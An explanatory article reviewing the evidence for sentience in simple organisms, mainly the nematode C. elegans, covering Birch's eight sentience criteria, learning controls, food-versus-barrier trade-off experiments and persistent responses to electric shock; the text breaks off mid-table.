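# Sentience in the Simplest Organisms: Nematodes, Jellyfish, Plants and Single Cells

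## What would count as evidence that a simple organism feels

Researchers have argued for sentience, the capacity to have feelings, in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons; in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have nerve cells but no brain; in plants; and in single cells such as bacteria and ciliates (swimming microbes covered in fine hairs). A related project is trying to rebuild the worm's nervous system in software. Some of these organisms cross a dangerous barrier to reach food, and some stop reacting to a harmless tap. None of them can report an experience, so the case for sentience depends on their behaviour and anatomy, and on how much can be inferred from these.

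### Consciousness, sentience, valence and nociception

Being conscious here means having any experience at all. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) contrasts a ball flying across a field with the child who chases it. Physics describes how both move, but only the child's motion feels like anything to the one moving. Consciousness in this sense doesn't require intelligence or the ability to reflect on one's own experience.

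Valence is how good or bad a state feels. Pain and boredom feel bad, while warmth and relief feel good. Birch reserves the word "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences with valence, so a creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced a kind of experiential white noise. If that noise felt neither good nor bad, having it would not count as sentience. Other authors use the word more loosely. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) defines sentience as the capacity to feel and includes seeing and hearing, although the evidence it reviews concerns pain, which counts on either definition.

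Nociception is the detection of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli by specialised receptors, and it can happen without any feeling. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a person touches a hot stove, the hand begins to pull away by reflex before the pain arrives. The pain therefore does not cause the withdrawal. When an animal jerks back from heat, it shows only that it can detect heat and move.

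Nociception alone can produce more than a brief reflex. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, notes that nociceptors become more sensitive around an injury, so even a light touch there triggers withdrawal, and an animal may protect the damaged part without feeling anything. In rats, nociceptive signals that reach only the spinal cord can still support simple avoidance learning.

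### Eight markers and a grade

If reflexes are not enough, something else has to be. The usual approach is to look for markers, features of behaviour or anatomy whose presence makes sentience more likely. The best-known current list comes from the 2021 review, which the British government commissioned while it was deciding which invertebrates a new animal welfare law should cover. Birch led the team. They started from a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had drawn up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind, revised it, and applied it to octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives. The eight criteria, with the short names that Crump and colleagues later gave them, are:

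1. **Nociception.** The animal has receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. **Sensory integration.** It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception.** Neural pathways connect the receptors to those regions.
4. **Analgesia.** Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own neurotransmitters alter its response to harm in the way one would expect if they dulled a bad feeling.
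5. **Motivational trade-offs.** It weighs a threat against an opportunity for reward, and decides flexibly.
6. **Flexible self-protection.** It guards, grooms or rubs a wound in a way that suggests it represents where on its body the harm is.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns to connect harm with a neutral stimulus, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. **Analgesia preference.** When injured, it learns to dose itself with a painkiller or anaesthetic, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of needs such as food.

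The reviewers rate their confidence that a group of animals meets each criterion, from "no confidence" to "very high confidence". They count only the criteria for which their confidence is high or very high.

| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade of evidence for sentience |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong |
| 5–6 | Strong |
| 3–4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely |

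In the bottom row, where the score is low, sentience is described as "unknown" if nobody has done the experiments and "unlikely" if good experiments show that the other markers are absent.

True crabs met five criteria in 2021, which counted as strong evidence of sentience. Other researchers have since applied the same criteria. *C. elegans* aside, animals with small nervous systems can meet many of them. Bees, wasps and ants already met four, and *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* adds a fifth, which raises the evidence for them to "strong". Birch also uses this kind of evidence to sort animals for policy into "sentience candidates", which merit precautions now, and "investigation priorities", which need more research first.

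Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb. They did not give the criteria numerical weights because the weights would have been arbitrary, but they regard the eighth as compelling on its own and the first as only a small part of any case. Nicola Clayton, the Cambridge psychologist who wrote the review's foreword, wondered whether some criteria tend to go together, such as the two that concern painkillers. If they do, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two independent criteria. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes considerable disagreement among specialists about which markers of pain are useful.

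The first four criteria all presuppose a nervous system, so a plant or a bacterium fails them before anyone runs an experiment. The reviewers deliberately worded the fifth to require signs of centralised processing, arguing that scientists would not support a test that an animal without a central nervous system could pass. This requirement causes no problem for an octopus, but it decides much of the question in advance for a plant or a single cell.

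### Why a marker proves nothing alone

Birch compares the criteria to symptoms of a disease. Each symptom makes the diagnosis more likely, and a patient can have any one of them without having the disease. How far a marker should move an opinion depends on how often it would turn up in creatures that feel nothing, and Bayes' rule makes the relation exact:

odds of sentience after finding the marker = odds before × (probability of the marker if sentient ÷ probability of the marker if not sentient)

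As an invented example, suppose someone gives an animal a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, which is odds of 1 to 9. They also think that 90 per cent of sentient animals would show a certain marker, and 45 per cent of non-sentient ones. Sentient animals would then be twice as likely to show the marker, so finding it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If the two percentages were equal, finding the marker would not change the odds.

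Nobody can measure these ratios, because that would require counting markers in animals known to feel nothing, and nobody has such a group. People rely instead on theories of consciousness, which conflict. Birch replies that a marker can be useful without agreement on a theory, because it raises the probability of sentience for anyone who gives some credence to a theory in which it is a sign of feeling, provided that it isn't evidence against feeling in any rival theory.

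Irvine warns that markers borrowed from mammals can mislead. Researchers use the rat grimace scale to score pain in laboratory rats from changes in the eyes, whiskers, nose and cheeks. The scale works because its users already accept that rats feel pain and only want to know when, and how badly. The grimace is close to a reflex, so a similar sign in an animal whose capacity to feel is in doubt would be poor evidence that it feels at all. To find out which markers have this weakness, Irvine checks an earlier list of fourteen against *C. elegans*, assuming that the worm has no experiences (which Irvine concedes may beg the question). The worm meets many of them. This is a reason to trust those markers less if one is sure that the worm is unfeeling, but someone who trusts the markers should instead take the possibility of worm sentience more seriously.

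### Kinds of learning, and the controls they need

Much of the evidence about simple organisms consists of claims that they learn. In each case, a more ordinary process could also explain the result, so an experiment supports the claim only if it includes a control that rules that process out.

Habituation is a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus, as when a person stops noticing a ticking clock. A response can also decline because of motor fatigue, in which the organism can no longer make the movement, or sensory adaptation, in which its receptors stop registering the stimulus. *Learning in Plants* requires ruling out both before calling the decline learning. The standard control is to present a new stimulus. If a different stimulus still produces a full response, the organism was not too tired to respond. If a strong new stimulus restores the response to the old one,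 an effect called dishabituation, sensory adaptation is also unlikely.

*Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* reports an experiment that used this control to distinguish learning from fatigue. The researchers exposed fruit flies to an odour until they stopped jumping at it, shook them hard for 75 seconds, and presented the odour again. When the training trials had been at least a minute apart, the shaken flies jumped more than flies that had been left to recover, which suggested that they had learned to ignore the odour. When the trials had been closer together, shaking made little difference, which suggested fatigue.

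The two versions of the test can also give conflicting results. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults' brain responses shrank as a tone was repeated and grew again when the frequency changed, but the response to the original tone did not recover afterwards.

*Sensitisation* is the reverse of habituation, in that the organism responds more readily after a strong or repeated stimulus. A control group that never receives the stimulus shows whether responses would have risen anyway. The 2021 reviewers did not count sensitisation as evidence because it doesn't require the organism to connect one event with another, and jellyfish and sea anemones show it. It matters mostly because it can be mistaken for the next kind of learning.

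In *classical conditioning*, an organism learns to respond to a neutral stimulus after meeting it together with one that already provokes a response. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had come before food. General arousal can produce a similar result, because an animal that has received several shocks may flinch at anything, including a light that predicted nothing. To test for this, experimenters give a control group the same number of lights and shocks, but at times when neither predicts the other. If these animals also flinch at the light, the experiment hasn't shown an association. Experimenters should also swap the stimuli between groups. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, discusses a study in which squid learned to attack a white ball and leave a black one alone. White was the rewarded colour for all of them, so the squid may just have seen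 it better.

*Operant conditioning*, also called instrumental learning, is learning that an action has a consequence. The control is a yoked partner, an animal that receives the same rewards or punishments at the same moments whatever it does. If the partner's behaviour changes in the same way, the change came from a general effect of the rewards or punishments, not from learning about the action. Operant conditioning can be hard to distinguish from habituation. A cuttlefish offered a prawn inside a glass tube strikes at it for a while and then stops. It may have learned that striking achieves nothing, or it may have habituated to the sight of the prawn. Experimenters looked for dishabituation and found none, which favours the first explanation, but they had only seven to thirteen animals in a group and could easily have missed it. In a similar experiment with squid, Schnell and colleagues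 could not rule out that the animals had run out of energy.

*Trace conditioning* is classical conditioning in which the neutral stimulus ends some time before the second stimulus begins. A test of it also needs the unpaired control. The gap must be longer than any trace the first stimulus leaves in the sense organs or the surroundings, because a lingering smell, for example, would turn the task back into ordinary conditioning.

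These distinctions matter as evidence of feeling because people can undergo the simplest kind of conditioning unconsciously. In experiments Birch cites, people learned to associate stimuli shown too briefly to notice. Blindsight patients, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can be conditioned to stimuli shown there. Rat spinal cords cut off from the brain can also be conditioned. People seem to do better at trace conditioning across a gap of about a second when they are aware of the stimuli, and there is similar but inconclusive evidence for operant conditioning. Birch's team therefore tightened the seventh criterion after 2021 to require more than the pairing of two overlapping stimuli.

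A missing control can lower an animal's grade. In 2021 the reviewers had high confidence that octopuses meet the eighth criterion, based on one experiment. Robyn Crook, a biologist, injected pygmy octopuses with acid in a chamber they liked, then gave them a local anaesthetic in another chamber, and they came to prefer the second. But no group received acid and then plain saline instead of the anaesthetic. Schnell and colleagues point out that the octopuses may therefore have learned to avoid the place where they were hurt without valuing the relief, and lower their confidence rating to medium. The published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), credits octopuses with six criteria, down from seven in the 2021 review, and calls the evidence strong rather than very strong. It credits squid with five criteria and calls that "substantial", one grade lower than the 2021 rule would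 give, so the rule is evidently as approximate as its inventors said.

### Two kinds of doubt

One kind of doubt about an organism is ignorance of a fact, which better experiments can reduce. Nobody knows, for example, whether the Milky Way has an even or odd number of stars, but it must be one or the other, leaving aside arguments about what counts as a star.

A man with a band of hair above his ears and a few strands on top is a borderline case of baldness. Counting every hair wouldn't settle whether he is bald, because nothing in the way people use the word "bald" fixes how few hairs are few enough. On a common view, there is no hidden fact about whether he is bald, and philosophers call this indeterminacy.

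Whether a worm feels may be uncertain for either of two reasons. The worm may feel something or nothing, and researchers have not yet found out which. Or "feels" may be a vague word, like "bald", so that even someone who knew everything about the worm's neurons and behaviour would have no yes-or-no answer to give. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness can have borderline cases, since it is hard to picture a state between having some experience and having none.

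## The nematode C. elegans: weighing food against harm with a few neurons

*C. elegans* lives in rotting plant matter and eats bacteria. Nearly all adults are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons. About 185 of these sit in a ring around the throat, and researchers increasingly call this ring a brain. About 85 neurons sense chemicals, touch, temperature, light or sound. Another 81, called interneurons, combine those signals and pass them on, and most of the rest drive muscles. Neurons have short names such as AWA or RIM, and each name usually covers a matching pair on the left and right.

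Biologists have traced the connections between all these neurons in electron microscope images, producing a complete wiring map, or connectome. Others have used it to try to rebuild the worm in software. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, count about 800 connections that every adult shares and roughly as many that differ from worm to worm. Neurons also affect one another without being connected, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. One of these chemicals helps determine how much danger a worm will accept to reach food.

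### Crossing a barrier to reach food

Diacetyl, the chemical that gives butter its smell, usually signals food to a worm. A strong sugar solution can kill a worm by drawing water out of it. In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) put ten worms in the middle of a ring of fructose one centimetre across, with two small drops of diacetyl outside it. After 15 minutes, they counted how many worms had left the ring.

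About 30 per cent of the worms crossed a ring of 2 M fructose (two moles per litre) when there was no odour, and about 80 per cent crossed when there was. Mutants without the receptor for diacetyl did not show this increase. Almost no well-fed worms crossed a 3 M ring, even with the odour present. This was still true after fifteen minutes without food, but about half crossed after an hour, and more did after five hours. Most of these figures are averages of as few as five runs of ten worms, so they are rough.

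An older form of the test uses copper, which is toxic to worms. As *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes it, the worms start on one side of a plate, the diacetyl is on the other, and a stripe of copper runs down the middle. Whether a worm crosses the copper depends on the relative concentrations of the two chemicals. Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, ran this test with 100 to 200 worms on each plate. About 20 per cent of well-fed worms crossed. More crossed after two hours without food, and the effect peaked at three hours. After three hours back on food, the worms crossed only as often as well-fed ones.

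Matty and colleagues also found that hungry worms crossed copper more readily even when there was no odour to attract them, but were no more attracted to diacetyl alone, except at one intermediate concentration. So hunger seems mainly to have made the worms less sensitive to copper. It did not make them bolder in general, since in the same layout they were no more willing than fed worms to cross salt or quinine, and were more willing to cross fructose at only one concentration. Ghosh and colleagues did find a clear effect of hunger with fructose, but they used a different layout and a stronger odour.

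### How the circuit strikes the balance

AWA neurons detect the diacetyl, and ASH neurons detect the sugar and several other harmful stimuli. Acting through other cells, AWA inhibits an interneuron called RIM, while ASH excites it. When RIM is active, the worm is more likely to back up and turn. A worm that smells food therefore tends to keep going, and one that meets a barrier tends to retreat.

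RIM also releases tyramine, a chemical relative of noradrenaline, which drifts to ASH and makes it more sensitive to the barrier. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, and RIM releases more tyramine. This loop makes a well-fed worm more cautious as it keeps running into the barrier. RIM has no synapse onto ASH, so nobody could have found the loop from the connectome alone.

Ghosh and colleagues disrupted the loop at several points. Mutants that lacked either tyramine or its receptor readily crossed the 3 M ring when they smelled food. Both avoided the ring normally when there was no odour, so they could still detect the threat. Restoring the receptor in ASH made the receptor mutants cautious again.

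Hunger inhibits RIM, which shuts the loop down. When the researchers silenced RIM in fed worms, about half of them crossed, as if they had gone an hour without food. Depriving these worms of food for an hour made no further difference. Adding tyramine to the plate made hungry worms as cautious as fed ones, unless they lacked the receptor. These experiments are strong evidence that the loop accounts for the effect of one hour's hunger. It does not fully account for the effect of longer hunger, because after five hours even worms without the receptor crossed more often.

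A small calculation shows how a circuit of this kind can produce a graded trade-off. It is only an illustration. The weights 0.75 and 0.4 come from a computer simulation that Ghosh and colleagues built, and the other numbers are invented. Let T be the strength of the threat signal and F the strength of the food odour, each between 0 and 1, and let H be a hunger term that is zero in a fed worm. The push to retreat is

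R = 0.75 × T − 0.4 × F − H

and the chance of crossing is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10R))

The chance is 50 per cent when R is zero, and it falls as the push to retreat grows.

| Threat T | Odour F | Hunger H | Push to retreat R | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.14 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.02 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.13 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 43% |
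| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.07 | 67% |

Hunger or a stronger odour raises the chance of crossing, and a stronger barrier lowers it. A handful of electronic parts could do the same calculation, although from the outside it looks like an animal deciding how much risk a meal is worth. Ghosh and colleagues also included the tyramine loop in their simulation, which they fitted only to the behaviour of fed worms. When they then added inhibition of RIM to represent hunger, the simulation roughly reproduced how hungry worms behaved, with and without the tyramine receptor.

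In later work, Matty and colleagues traced part of the effect of longer hunger to the gut, whose cells appear to release an insulin-like molecule that acts on neurons. The worms' fat stores had not changed after three hours without food, and neither the smell of bacteria nor the touch of small beads kept unfed worms cautious, so their caution probably depends on whether food has been reaching the gut.

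In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another way that hunger affects this decision, using a barrier of glycerol, which also dries worms out. The ADF neurons, which release serotonin, normally respond to diacetyl only when AWA passes the signal on. In a fasting worm, they produce their own diacetyl receptor, and the serotonin they release makes the worm more likely to cross. Infection of the gut with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes ADF even more sensitive, but the extra serotonin makes the worm less likely to cross, so infected hungry worms cross no more often than fed ones. The infection did not change how the worms responded to the odour alone or to the barrier alone.

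Other conflicts between food and harm involve more of the nervous system. *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans* identifies more than a dozen kinds of neuron that influence whether a worm leaves food paired with a repellent smell. Three or four kinds of neuron are enough to roughly explain the barrier experiments, although the living worm uses more.

### Does the trade-off suggest feeling?

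The worm appears to meet the criterion of motivational trade-offs for pain. Irvine assumes that it feels nothing and so concludes that trade-offs in themselves are not a sign of pain.

Of the fourteen criteria on the earlier list, Irvine accepts only one without conditions: learning to avoid a place where something harmful happened. Goldfish, for example, learned which part of a tank gave them shocks and remembered it for at least a day. Worms can learn to avoid a smell that came with acid and remember it for up to a day, but they can avoid a smell by moving to wherever it is weaker, without any record of where things are. Trade-offs are among five criteria that count only if the behaviour is complex enough, meaning that the animal combines many kinds of information or draws on flexible, lasting learning.

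Irvine's emphasis on places comes from Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's theory that experience depends on an integrated model of the animal's own body as it moves through space. Barron and Klein deny that *C. elegans* has such a model. Someone who rejects their theory has less reason to treat memory of a place as better evidence of feeling than memory of a smell.

Zalucki and colleagues instead assume that the worm is sentient, meaning consciously aware, and ask which neurons would then produce its experience. Their example is octanol, a chemical whose smell worms avoid. A feeding worm quickly backs away from weak octanol and then goes on feeding, while a hungry worm takes longer to stop and then leaves in a new direction. The researchers trace this difference to two kinds of sensory neuron, including ASH, and three kinds of interneuron, including RIM.

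They then compare this circuit with the spinal circuit for the stretch reflex, the retina, and the first area of the cortex to receive visual signals. All of these pass signals through layers of interneurons in a broadly similar way. They argue that in people, none of these produces experience by itself. For instance, stimulating the visual pathway further along with an electrode can make a person see flashes of light without any input from the eye. They conclude that the worm's circuit probably produces no experience either, and that making trade-offs is therefore not a criterion for experience.

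This is a good argument against treating any trade-off as proof of feeling, but a much weaker argument that the worm feels nothing. The circuits are only loosely alike. The authors note that the retina has less feedback than the worm's circuit and that the visual pathway has more. They also look for experience in the smallest circuit that can produce the behaviour. People feel pain when they touch a hot stove, even though the pain doesn't arise in the circuit that pulls the hand away. If a worm feels anything, the feeling might depend on many more of the neurons in its head.

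Zalucki and colleagues also ask what experience could add to the explanation of a behaviour once a circuit accounts for it. They raise the same question about hunger in mice, where researchers have found neurons that drive the search for food. The question is fair, but it applies to every animal with a nervous system, including humans, so it gives no special reason to doubt that worms feel.

They credit the worm with five of the eight criteria, which would count as strong evidence of sentience on the scale that Birch's team used in 2021. Birch credits it with only the first, nociception. He counts a trade-off only when an animal represents a risk and an opportunity and weighs them against each other, and he thinks the worm merely reacts to what it senses at the time. He still regards nematodes as an investigation priority, and would accept them as sentience candidates if they met many of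 the criteria.

Birch describes the worm's mechanism as a single inhibitory synapse between a neuron that detects the threat and one that registers an internal state, and argues that something so direct has little to do with sentience. This description is too simple, because hunger acts by several routes. The signaling chemical tyramine reaches the threat-detecting neuron ASH without a synapse and makes it more sensitive, and hunger removes this effect. Hunger also acts through the gut and through serotonin. Each of these routes adjusts how strongly neurons respond, which doesn't show that the worm represents food or danger, but they do weaken the part of Birch's argument that relies on the mechanism being so direct.

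The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs repeats the description of a single synapse but draws a different lesson from it. When a male fruit fly courts a female, rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so the fly keeps courting despite danger. To someone who doesn't know the circuit, this looks like a weighed decision. Brembs worries that neuroscientists will keep finding such circuits, and that every criterion based on a type of behaviour could be defined away in turn. If a trade-off no longer counts as evidence of sentience once someone explains it, the only animals that still meet the criterion may be those whose brains we don't yet understand.

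### Seven ways to make a trade-off

In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Simon Brown (not the Deborah Brown who wrote with Zalucki and Key) and Birch (2025) try to explain which trade-offs should count and why. They exclude trade-offs that evolution has already settled. Some parasitic wasps, for example, must decide when to stop laying eggs in one patch of caterpillars or aphids and look for another. They seem to follow a fixed rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have met. The rule works well on average, and the wasp doesn't have to feel that a patch is good or bad to follow it.

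There is an old argument that feeling helps animals make trade-offs as they go along. In the 1980s and 1990s the physiologist Michel Cabanac and colleagues studied rats that had to go through a tunnel, sometimes a cold one, to reach food or a sweet drink. How much the rats drank changed smoothly with both the temperature and the sweetness. Cabanac argued that rats compare things as different as cold and sweetness by how good or bad each feels, much as people compare goods by price. Simon Brown has questioned this because pain often makes it harder for a person to think about anything else, so it could interfere with a careful trade-off.

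Brown and Birch respond by listing seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off. Four of them involve sentience.

| Mechanism | How it produces the trade-off | Involves sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers its feelings along with other information | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | Several feelings occur together, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
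| Attention capture | Motives compete before they become conscious, and the one feeling that wins drives the action | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Earlier feelings trained a habit, which may now run without any | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states compete and suppress one another | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal trained a habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | An inherited rule balances costs and benefits | No |

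Brown and Birch give hungry worms as their example of unconscious capture, which differs from attention capture mainly in whether the winning state is felt. That is the point in dispute, so their table is useful as a list of possibilities but can't show which row the worm belongs in. They classify the worm's case as unconscious because its circuit is simple and, in their view, lacks any representation.

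It would help to know whether people need consciousness to weigh a reward against a harm, but there is hardly any evidence. Brown and Birch know of no experiments on unconscious trade-offs like those on unconscious conditioning.

### Is representation what matters?

Brown and Birch think a trade-off is better evidence when the animal draws on a representation of its surroundings, and better still when it combines several senses, uses memory, or shows effects on attention. They find some of these features in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees, but none in nematodes.

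Their example is a study of bumblebees, which chose between a feeder on a hot surface and one at room temperature. When both held equally sweet sugar water, the bees nearly always took the cooler one, but most put up with the heat when the hot feeder was much sweeter. A bee had to choose where to land before it could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so it must have used what it had learned on earlier visits. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the pattern held even when the feeders were empty. A worm at a barrier, by contrast, already senses both the odour and the sugar. Diacetyl attracts it whether or not there is any food, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it represents the food itself.

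Competing reflexes are enough to explain the worm's behaviour, so the barrier experiments should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely it is that worms feel. The bee result rules out more of the simple explanations, because reflexes to heat and sugar cannot explain where a bee lands.

Whether feeling itself requires representation is less clear. A stubbed toe hurts without any planning or memory, so an animal that lived entirely in the present and represented very little might hurt in the same way. Human brains also do a great deal of complicated processing unconsciously, as Brown and Birch point out, so an animal could represent the world and feel nothing. The requirement is best read as a rule about which trade-offs are informative, and failing it does not show that a worm lacks feelings.

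It is also hard to distinguish representing something from merely reacting to it inside a nervous system. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the slow tyramine signal works as a kind of memory, because it keeps the worm alert to a danger it met minutes earlier. Brown and Birch reply in effect that hunger and tyramine only raise or lower the sensitivity of neurons. But a bee's memory of a hot feeder must also consist of changes in how its neurons respond to one another. The behavioural test, whether the animal can act on something it isn't currently sensing, is clearer. It also partly answers Brembs, because a bee that passes it still passes after someone has mapped the circuit.

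Zalucki and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gourgou and colleagues in which worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze, using touch and their sense of body position. The worms still went the right way after the experimenters removed the food cues. Zalucki and colleagues take this to mean that worms use maps of their surroundings, which would contradict Barron and Klein. Brown and Birch accept that worms may be capable of some spatial learning, and say that they may turn out to be sentient.

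A worm could reach the correct arm without a map, though, by learning to turn left or to follow a particular pattern of touch. One could test this by starting a trained worm from the opposite side of the junction. A worm that has learned a turn will turn the same way as before and end up in the wrong arm, whereas one that has learned a place will turn the other way.

Showing that a worm remembers places would not show that it makes trade-offs between them. To test for trade-offs, an experimenter would have to train worms to expect rich food behind a barrier in one arm of a maze and poor food with no barrier in the other, then remove the food, odours and barrier and see which arm they choose. If their choices shifted smoothly with how good the food and how bad the barrier had been, the worms would be doing much the same as the bees.

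## The nematode's lasting states, and whether every animal should be presumed conscious

A worm at a barrier reacts to chemicals it senses at that moment. But fear, at least in people, can outlast its cause. A driver who narrowly misses a crash may shake for minutes afterward. If worms also had states that outlasted their causes, those states would be harder to dismiss as reflexes.

### Running from an electric shock

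Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, describe what may be such a state. They put worms on a small patch of bacteria, gave them at least an hour to settle, and passed an alternating current through the agar between two plates six centimetres apart. At 30 volts the worms immediately sped up from about 0.1 mm a second, their normal speed on food, to two or three times that. After only five seconds of current, they stayed fast for about a minute and a half. At 75 volts most of them slowed down during the shock and sped up when it ended, and after a 45-second shock they stayed fast for more than two minutes.

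The team tested several more mundane explanations. Worms crawl faster off food than on it, so the shocked worms might have sped up only because they had left the food patch. But worms on a full lawn of bacteria sped up just as much, and worms on a dish with stripes of food crawled at least as fast on the stripes as between them. Heat wasn't the cause either, since five seconds at 30 volts did not measurably warm the agar, and mutants that cannot sense temperature still responded. Under continuous current the worms slowed down again after about five and a half minutes, which could have been fatigue. But worms that received five half-minute shocks with breaks in between kept speeding up for much longer, so muscle fatigue probably didn't cause the slowdown.

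Mutants with a defective sense of touch or smell responded more or less normally. The worms that responded poorly had defects in one of two calcium channels, proteins that let calcium into a cell when the voltage across its membrane changes. Skates and catsharks use one of these channels to detect electric fields. Reducing this channel in the worm's neurons weakened the response, and restoring it only in mutants' muscles did not bring the response back. The current therefore does not simply drive the muscles. How long the response lasts depends on neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals. Mutants that cannot process most of these properly sped up less at 30 volts but took much longer to calm down. Tyramine, which makes well-fed worms cautious at a barrier, seems to play no part.

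Tee and colleagues suggest that the worm's state may be a form of emotion similar to fear. They rely on four features that the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed for recognising emotion in any animal. An emotional state outlasts its cause, is stronger when the cause is stronger, is positive or negative, and generalises, meaning that different causes can trigger it and it changes responses to other things. Tee and colleagues think the shock response has the first three features and possibly the fourth.

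The first two features are weak evidence of feeling, because a bell also rings louder and longer when someone strikes it harder. The second also doesn't always hold, since a minute at 75 volts didn't make the worms speed up. Risley, Kelly and colleagues had already found that shocks can paralyse worms and make their muscles twitch (*Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs*, 2016), so a strong current may disable a worm without frightening it more.

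Tee and colleagues infer that the shock is bad for the worm because the worm ignores food, but the shock might just switch off whatever normally slows a worm down on bacteria. They also use this observation as evidence that the state carries over, so they count it twice. A better test would be to pair the shock with a neutral smell and see whether worms later avoid the smell. There is little work of this kind. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* reports that most experiments on aversive learning in *C. elegans* have used starvation, not signals of pain or injury.

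The same laboratory has since published instructions for repeating the experiment, in *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents the experiment as a way to study how neural activity outlasts a stimulus, which matters for memory and decision-making as well as emotion. The experiment is well suited to this whether or not the worm feels fear.

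### Learning, painkillers and sleep

Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023), in *The Conscious Nematode*, review most of the other evidence. Worms do learn. They normally crawl towards salt, but after fifteen minutes or more in salt without food, they avoid it. This aversion fades within five minutes and depends on changes in the sensitivity of three sensory neurons, so it may not involve any knowledge that salt goes with hunger. Other changes last longer. Worms exposed to the harmful bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* learn to avoid it, although they may like its taste, and some of their descendants avoid it too.

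The limits of this learning matter more for the question of consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that unlimited associative learning is a sign that consciousness has evolved. An animal with this capacity can learn about a new combination of sights, smells and textures as a whole, build one association on another, and connect events separated in time. Becerra and colleagues cite work by Bhatla (2014) in which worms failed at trace conditioning, which tests the last of these abilities. There is also no evidence that worms learn combinations as wholes.

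As evidence that worms can build one association on another, Becerra and colleagues cite experiments on *blocking*, in which an animal that already knows that one signal predicts an event learns little about a second signal presented with the first. Blocking is more than the simplest kind of conditioning, but it shows that old learning can interfere with new learning, which doesn't establish that worms can build on what they have learned. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning only as a positive sign of consciousness, and do not treat any of these failures as proof that an animal is unconscious.

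The worm has an opioid system with components closely related to those in mammals. In a passage accompanying a forum repost of Quaid's summary, *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Kristin Andrews also cites a 2007 experiment in which morphine had a dose-dependent effect on how long nematodes took to react to heat. This fits the fourth of the eight criteria, but a drug can slow a reflex without relieving any feeling. An injured worm that sought out morphine would be much better evidence. Branding reports in *Can a marker approach exclude?* that the neurologist and psychiatrist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt concluded in 2016 that roundworms do not dose themselves with painkillers. Their conclusion needs checking because they also thought that roundworms make no trade-offs, and the barrier experiments suggest otherwise.

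At the end of each larval stage, a worm sleeps for about two hours. It stops moving, takes up a typical posture and becomes harder to rouse, and it later makes up for disturbed sleep. About three-quarters of the neurons that are active when it is awake become inactive. The anaesthetics isoflurane and ketamine also change its behaviour, though propofol, which reliably makes people unconscious, has no effect. These findings show that the worm's nervous system can switch between overall states. In people, this kind of switch can remove consciousness, but that doesn't show that the worm is conscious when it is awake.

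Activity across the waking brain is also organised. A worm changing direction often follows a fixed sequence, moving forward, backing up, turning, then moving forward again. Kato and colleagues (2015) found a matching sequence of activity spread over many neurons. It continued even when they silenced an important neuron that passes commands towards the muscles, so it was not just a by-product of the movement. Becerra and colleagues take this to mean that the worm represents its own actions internally. If they are right, some critics of the barrier experiments go too far in saying that the worm represents nothing. But a pattern of activity that produces a turn is still much less than a representation of food or danger.

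None of these explanations mentions a feeling, but *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* (2026) points out that this does not rule out experience in the worm.

### Six hallmarks of minimal consciousness

Becerra and colleagues ask only whether the worm has any experience, which it could have without being able to suffer. They compare the evidence with six hallmarks from the literature.

| Hallmark | Does the worm have it? | Main evidence |
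|---|---|---|
| Distinct overall states of the nervous system | Yes | Sleep, anaesthesia, coordinated activity |
| Binding information together | Yes | Combines chemical, mechanical and thermal signals |
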